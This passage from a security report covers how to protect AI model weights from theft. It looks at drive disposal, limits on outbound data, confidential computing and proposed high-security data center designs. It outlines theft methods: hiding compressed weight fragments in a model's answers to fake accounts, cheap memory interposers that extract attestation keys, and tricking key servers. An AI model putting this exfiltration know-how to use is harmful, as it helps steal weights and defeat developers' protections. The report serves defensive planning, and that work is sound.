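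The operator should store failed drives in a locked room inside the secure area and destroy them often. The stolen SAP drives had been moved out of a secure data center into an ordinary building. Six months of failed drives are also a more attractive target than a week's worth.

### What large cloud operators publish

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have published short descriptions of similar procedures. Amazon says that storage devices stay under its control until it has decommissioned them using techniques from NIST's guidelines. Google says it tracks drives by barcode, wipes them, checks the result and physically destroys any it can't wipe. Microsoft also cites NIST and says it destroys drives it can't erase.

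These accounts describe what is supposed to happen, but they don't report how many drives failed a check, went missing or turned up outside the company, so readers can't use them to compare how well the three companies' procedures work. They are also written mainly for customers worried about their own data. An AI developer that rents servers would need a contract that covers the drives holding its weights and gives it the right to witness the destruction of those drives.

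### What a sample can show

NIST no longer expects companies to read back the contents of a sample of wiped drives unless their own rules require it. For routine checks on individual drives, it makes sense to rely on the drive's own status report, which is quicker and available for every drive. But the status report could be wrong, and reading back a sample is a way to find out.

If 1% of drives were not wiped properly, as in the earlier example of a site with 100,000 drives, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one drive in 10,000 was not wiped properly, the chance of picking it falls to 3% (300 ÷ 10,000).

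A clean sample of 300 drives gives reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In a batch of 10,000, up to about 100 drives could still hold readable data. The test may also miss some of these drives. If it detects only half of them, the chance that a sample of 300 reveals a 1% failure rate falls from 95% to about 78%. A test that reads drives through their normal connection could miss every drive whose old data is readable only on the chips.

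Faults in a drive's firmware usually affect many drives of the same model. If a fault leaves data on half of them, taking apart five gives a 97% chance of finding it. An operator can therefore do a few expensive laboratory tests on each model and firmware version before buying thousands of drives, then use cheap checks on every drive to catch human mistakes. Neither will reliably detect the theft of a single drive, which the serial number comparison is meant to catch.

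### Destruction or reuse

Reuse keeps working drives out of landfill, recovers some of their value and avoids some of the emissions from making new ones. Circular Drive Initiative (2024), an industry effort to extend the life of drives, recommends that owners purge them with a method approved in IEEE 2883, check each drive's log and verify the result. Purging may also be more reliable than shredding drives in a badly chosen shredder.

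The case for destroying drives is that a company can't get them back after selling them if the purge turns out to be flawed. The company might learn years later, when the drives have gone through three resellers, that one model's erase command never worked. Buyers of some self-encrypting drives similarly learned that the drives' locks didn't work.

Money alone favors selling a drive only if its resale price is higher than the expected loss from exposure:

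resale price > P(exposure) × loss

Suppose that a used drive sells for $200 and that losing the model would cost $500 million. Selling the drive makes sense only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 2.5 million. In the earlier example of an inference drive and a random buyer, a readable drive had a 2% chance of exposing the model (80% × 50% × 5%). The purge must therefore fail on no more than 1 drive in 50,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the operator would have to test about 150,000 drives, more than the whole site has, and find no failures.

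If a drive has held only an old model whose loss would cost, say, $1 million, a purge that fails on up to 1% of drives would be acceptable, and a clean sample of 300 would be enough to check it. Both limits would be 20 times stricter if the buyer were looking for weights. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest destroying drives that have held a current model, and purging and selling drives that never held weights. For drives that have held only older models, the choice depends on how quickly the model is losing value and whether it could do anything dangerous.

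Reuse inside the company is a reasonable compromise for many drives, as long as they are purged before they move to a less secure team. Connolly cites a Blancco survey in which over 30% of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed devices that still held data. That is about one enterprise in ten. Blancco profits from such findings, so the number could be inflated, but it is easy to redeploy a device by mistake while it still holds data.

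An operator can remove and destroy a server's cache and boot drives and still sell the processors and accelerators. Eight cache drives at $1,000 each are worth about 1.5% of a $550,000 machine. On a DGX B300, the management controller is on a replaceable module, so the operator can destroy that too. The operator also has to decide whether to destroy network cards that have their own storage. If the accelerators are an in-house design that the company wants to keep secret, they have to be destroyed as well, and the server loses most of its resale value.

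## Protecting weights on running machines from people with physical access

A running server is harder to protect than a retired drive, which the operator can wipe or shred because nobody needs its data any more. The server has to hold the weights in a form its chips can compute with, and technicians, guards and often another company's staff can walk up to it.

### Controls on who can reach the weights

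| Control | What it stops | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer stored copies | Theft from a forgotten backup or laptop | Access to any copy that remains |
| Keys on a separate server | Theft of a drive or an unplugged server | Control of a running server or of the key server |
| Narrow software interfaces | Staff copying the files | Software flaws, or administrator access beneath the interface |
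| Two-person authorization | One dishonest employee, or one stolen password | Collusion or careless approval |
| Device sweeps | Hidden recorders and transmitters | Devices inside a server, or planted after the sweep |
| Insider programs | People who show warning signs | People who show none |
| Limits on outbound data | Bulk copying over a network | Patience, compression or a drive carried out of the door |

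RAND's security levels add these measures in stages. At SL2, weights stay off laptops. At SL3, where a key goal is to reduce the risk from employees, RAND adds interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it. SL5 calls for completely isolated networks, physical limits on outbound data and purpose-built hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights.

A developer can delete old backups and stray checkpoints, but it can't do much to reduce the number of copies in use. Kimi K3 fills about two-thirds of the accelerator memory in a DGX B300, so a site running it on 12,500 such servers would have about 12,500 copies in memory. The developer can realistically aim to have fewer copies that someone could carry away or open with a single password.

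A separate key server protects unplugged machines but not running ones, which have already fetched the key and decrypted the weights.

With a narrow interface, a researcher submits a job and gets back the results, but never the weight files. Research into how a model works internally doesn't fit this arrangement easily because it needs direct access to the weights. The draft *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, would let such research run next to the weights, but only with code the organization has tested and signed. It bans live coding there, so even a small change to an experiment could require another round of testing.

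Two-person authorization is strongest when each person holds only part of a cryptographic key, so that neither can act alone. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, the chance that two employees picked at random would both steal is about one in a million. But an insider who picks the second approver can choose a friend, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. It would be safer for the software to pick the approver.

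A sweep for hidden devices found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, but a sweep of a server room probably wouldn't find a small device under a memory module inside one of thousands of servers. Installing such a device normally requires shutting the server down, so an operator could inspect every server that goes offline without explanation before returning it to service. This would require many inspections because hardware in AI data centers fails often.

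Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting insiders at five levels, based on how close a person gets to the weights. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The organization would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where it would also interview them and their references. They doubt that this is enough against states, because a private company can use only the sources it may lawfully consult. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also make some monitoring difficult.

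### Limits on outbound data

The time needed to send a model over a network depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office connection. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, so the security team has much longer to notice. If hardware enforces the speed limit, an attacker who takes over every computer on the site still can't send data any faster.

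But users' answers have to leave through the same connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user of a text-only service gets ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily users sends out a terabyte every eight hours. If the service were spread over 100 sites, each would take about 33 days to send a terabyte, but the company would have to guard all 100. For a terabyte to take a year to leave a single site, the company could serve only about 91,000 such users from it.

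Strict limits on how fast data can leave therefore suit models that a company mostly uses itself. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They suggest reducing outgoing data by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers cross the boundary. They leave the speed limit open because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects.

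A limit on network speed does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A person who takes ten minutes to walk out with a full 3.84 TB drive moves data at an average of 51 gigabits per second. If a company slows its network to 1 megabit per second but doesn't guard its drives, it mostly gives thieves a reason to steal drives instead.

### Compression and three defenses

Brown and colleagues studied an attacker who has already broken into the servers that answer users' questions. The attacker cannot plug in a USB drive, so they hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake accounts. The time this takes in days is:

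T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the data sent to each user per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

The table applies the formula to the paper's example, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. It uses the top of the paper's ranges for the attacker, which is 200,000 fake accounts and 10% of each answer carrying hidden data. It also uses the paper's 0.1% daily chance of detection.

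| What users receive | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, over 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days, 99% | 4.5 hours, over 99% |

The results depend heavily on the daily chance of detection, which is a guess. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only attack would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%. The formula also assumes that sending more data doesn't make detection more likely, which favors the attacker.

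A thief can compress a model this far because, unlike a company serving customers, a thief can repair the damage afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much data as its developer had used. At 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the original size, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. At 0.58 bits per weight, it scored 48.4%. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights rather than the retraining.

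The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though it also got much less retraining. The paper's most alarming figure, compression of up to 100 times or more, comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not test how well the compressed model worked.

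Leading models may also be harder to compress, because some developers already store them at low precision. Kimi K3 uses about 4 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits it would take up about 400 GB, and sending it at 1 megabit per second would take 37 days instead of 144. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model of that size would still work after such compression, but a company setting an outbound limit should allow for the possibility.

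The paper also tests three defenses on small models:

- Training the weights to be harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. A theft that took 188 days would take at most about 207.
- Changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, is supposed to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo the changes for one layer and get useful weights from it in a few dozen training steps. Recovering the whole model was much harder.
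- A hidden watermark recorded when and where each copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after more training.

Brown and colleagues favor the watermark because it takes few resources and works reasonably well. It is also the only one of the three that clearly helps against physical theft. If each server's copy has its own mark, a model that turns up online can be traced to a particular server, and perhaps to the technician who replaced its drives. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

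### How confidential computing protects weights in use

With confidential computing, the processor keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a program is using it, in a protected area called an enclave or trusted execution environment. In theory, this lets a developer run its model on another company's servers without that company being able to read the weights. The leaders and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

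The developer sends the weights to the server encrypted and releases the key only after attestation:

1. As the server starts, its processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the fingerprints with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The developer's key server, which is somewhere else, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
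4. If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights into the enclave.

NVIDIA describes the same order, in which model keys are released only after the environment passes an integrity check. Without this check, an operator could start an altered program that saves the weights to a file.

An enclave in the main processor is not enough to protect the weights, because accelerators do most of the computation and, on ordinary servers, the weights travel to them unencrypted. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, with confidential computing the processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Hardware firewalls keep the operating system and the cloud company's administrators out of that region.

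Not every chip supports confidential computing. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support it, and that Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's. A thief who could choose among them would target the least protected chip, so strong protection on the NVIDIA servers does little for a model that also runs on less protected chips.

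*CloakLM* proposes scrambling where the weights sit in an accelerator's memory, so that someone who reads the raw memory, or records what crosses the link to it, doesn't know which numbers belong to which part of the model. The scrambling is meant to avoid the delays that confidential computing adds. But the server needs the real order to run the model, so an attacker who also controls its software might be able to find that order.

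### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that broke the main commercial versions of confidential computing, using small devices placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Two more attacks followed in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Result |
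|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Reads and changes Intel-protected memory, and also breaks AMD's protection |
| WireTap (2025) | Device on DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Device on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracts attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers |
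| DDRop (2026) | Device on DDR5 memory | Low | Forges Intel attestation and interferes with AMD's protection |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the host's software | None | Reads and changes AMD-protected memory and forges attestation |

The costs of the first two come from The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, also says the device costs less than 50 euros. These costs are within the $1,000 that RAND allows for amateurs, though the attacks require more skill than an amateur's and the attacker still has to get to the server. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites an account that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, about as long as a technician might spend replacing a part.

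Stolen attestation keys are especially dangerous for weights because an attacker can use one to trick the developer's key server into sending the model's key to an unprotected machine. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the server that holds the weights. If the key server trusts any genuine chip, an attacker could buy a similar server and extract its attestation key at home. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only chips it has recorded as its own or its cloud provider's.

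*TEE.fail* also affected NVIDIA's accelerators, even though the device was attached to the main processor's memory. The researchers ran accelerator workloads outside the enclave while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. Thiergart and colleagues attribute the weakness to the reliance of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips on the main processor's enclave for memory isolation and code checks. None of these teams stole a leading model's weights or read an accelerator's own memory, which is inside the chip package and harder to reach.

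The chipmakers mostly replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. After WireTap, Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. That is reasonable for a company with its own building, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust whoever controls the building.

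*WireTap* suggests several fixes, according to SecurityWeek, including avoiding encryption that always turns the same data into the same scrambled text and running memory at higher speeds, which makes it harder to record. Later attacks suggest that speed alone won't be enough. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact board that runs at the full speed of DDR5 and takes minutes to install. The paper traces the problem to the processor's being able to tell that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so an attacker can make it accept old data as new.

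*Mior* (2026) undermines the argument that physical security is enough, because a cloud administrator, or a hacker with the same access, could carry out the attack entirely in software. A flaw in the protocol that connects to enclaves may also help attackers, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, but in all seven an attacker could still make the client check a genuine server and send its data to a compromised one.

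These attacks matter most for plans to put valuable models in customers' own buildings. NVIDIA has published a design for this in which the developer is supposed to keep exclusive control of the weights, but the customer's staff can open the hardware whenever they like. The design is useful against curious administrators and ordinary hackers. A developer that used it to protect a dangerous model from the customer would be depending on protection that the chipmakers say they don't guarantee.

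Confidential computing is still worth using inside a guarded building. Without it, anyone with administrator access can copy the weights from memory using ordinary software. Confidential computing generally forces that person to find a new flaw or install a device without getting caught.

### Two designs for the strongest attackers

Certification to a common security standard is little evidence that a data center protects weights on running machines from people with physical access. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank FAI, reviewed the most widely used standards and found that they were not designed for AI training. For example, they assume that an operator can inspect traffic at set points in the network, but the fast links between accelerators have no such points. FAI recommends starting from a proven standard and adding rules for AI.

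The *SL5 Standard* does this with the US government's main catalog of security controls. Its first draft, from March 2026, comes from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on buildings and chips, which take years to prepare.

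In the draft, models and the staff who work on them use a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in smaller isolated networks within it, called weight enclaves (distinct from the enclaves inside a processor), each in a single building. The rooms follow US rules for handling intelligence secrets, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no wireless devices, and double doors that let people through one at a time. Encrypted links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

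The servers that run protected models also go in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, because chips give off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers they process. *Kraken* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which signals related to a language model's weights were still detectable at a distance from an NVIDIA gaming card. This falls far short of recovering a trillion weights from a rack of servers, but *Kraken* notes that an attacker may need far fewer if a company has only adjusted a small part of a model that anyone can download.

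The most difficult requirements concern the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control their own memory, encrypt the links between them, run only signed code and detect tampering. Current products have only some of these features, and they don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak weights. Ascend-CC, a research design, removes the need to trust the main processor, which would help against attacks like TEE.fail. Buyers have to request such features before a chip is designed, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has little time left to ask.

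RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of protecting a site that runs finished models but never trains them, and so needs fewer people, programs and connections. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each component does exactly what its specification requires.

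A data diode can stop an attacker from sending commands back through an outbound link, but it can't alone stop pieces of the weights from leaving through the link along with the model's answers. The barriers between the system's parts are therefore at least as important, because they have to keep the weights away from that link.

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
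| Main barrier | Isolated networks with a hard limit on outbound data | Strict partitions and one-way links |
| Main cost | Slower research, and training across several sites may be impossible | Limited connections and fixed software |
| Biggest uncertainty | Accelerators with the required features, and vetting of staff | Whether the complete system works as designed |

RAND says that such a site could be built today with proven technologies, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that these technologies have not yet been combined into a complete site. Thiergart and colleagues sound less confident about timing, partly because researchers constantly need to change their software, whereas the software at RAND's site would rarely change.

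Neither design seems to have been built in full, and no public test shows how well either would resist a skilled team trying to steal a model. Many of the parts are already in use elsewhere. Governments have long used shielded rooms, two-person rules and data diodes, and cloud companies now sell confidential computing. A limit on outbound data strict enough to stop someone from copying out a leading model is less proven, at least in public. The *SL5 Standard* lets a company's security chief certify its rooms, but lists as an open question whether this means much without a government inspector.

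### What leading developers say they do

OpenAI said in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to storage containing research models' weights, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. The same year, it called for accelerators that decrypt weights only after attestation. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's SL2 for models with any of several dangerous abilities, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it.

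Anthropic has described its controls in the most detail. In May 2025 it began applying a security standard called ASL-3 to its strongest models. It listed controls including two-person authorization for access to weights, a rule that only approved software can run on staff computers, and early limits on outbound bandwidth. In a separate paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic described how confidential computing could protect both weights and customers' data. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, describes the technology as promising for protecting weights, particularly those of models with dangerous capabilities.

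None of the three companies publishes test results that would let outsiders judge these controls. A statement that two people must approve access doesn't show how often approvers refuse or whether an administrator can get around the rule.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force in 2025, Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". The promise did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

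*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their own data centers, so copies of the weights must be there. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, that company's team could get unlimited physical access, change the access logs and extract the weights. Habryka objected that Anthropic's actions didn't match its written promise, though he did not consider its choice especially reckless.

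Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the scenario was outside the policy, because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders and he read the term as covering people at partner companies. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve it. His main concern at that level of AI capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

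Habryka thought that almost nobody else would call a cloud company's executives insiders at Anthropic. He estimated that counting them as insiders would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats the policy covers, instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky pointed to the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider, which he thought supported his own reading. But he said he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to the systems that process them. This supports Habryka's objection, because a data center executive can have access to the machines without permission to see the weights.

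They also disagreed about whether such a theft would work. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in and read customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. This is good evidence that the servers are protected against a dishonest administrator. The memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 support Habryka's view that a skilled team with free access to the hardware is much harder to stop. However, no one has publicly demonstrated such an attack on a server running Claude.

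Habryka's argument is weaker on the likelihood of theft. He guessed that there was a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A cloud company caught stealing a model would lose the trust of its other customers, and each of the three earns far more from those customers than it could gain from a model that may be outdated in months. But this reason to doubt a theft depends on the cloud companies' incentives rather than on Anthropic's security, which the policy promised.

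Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. That version, 3.0, came out in February 2026 and changed much more than the wording. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. They add that Anthropic now argues some of its old commitments made sense only under certain conditions. The company has moved its security plans to a separate published roadmap. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now mainly promises to make a good argument for its decisions, and that it judges those arguments itself.
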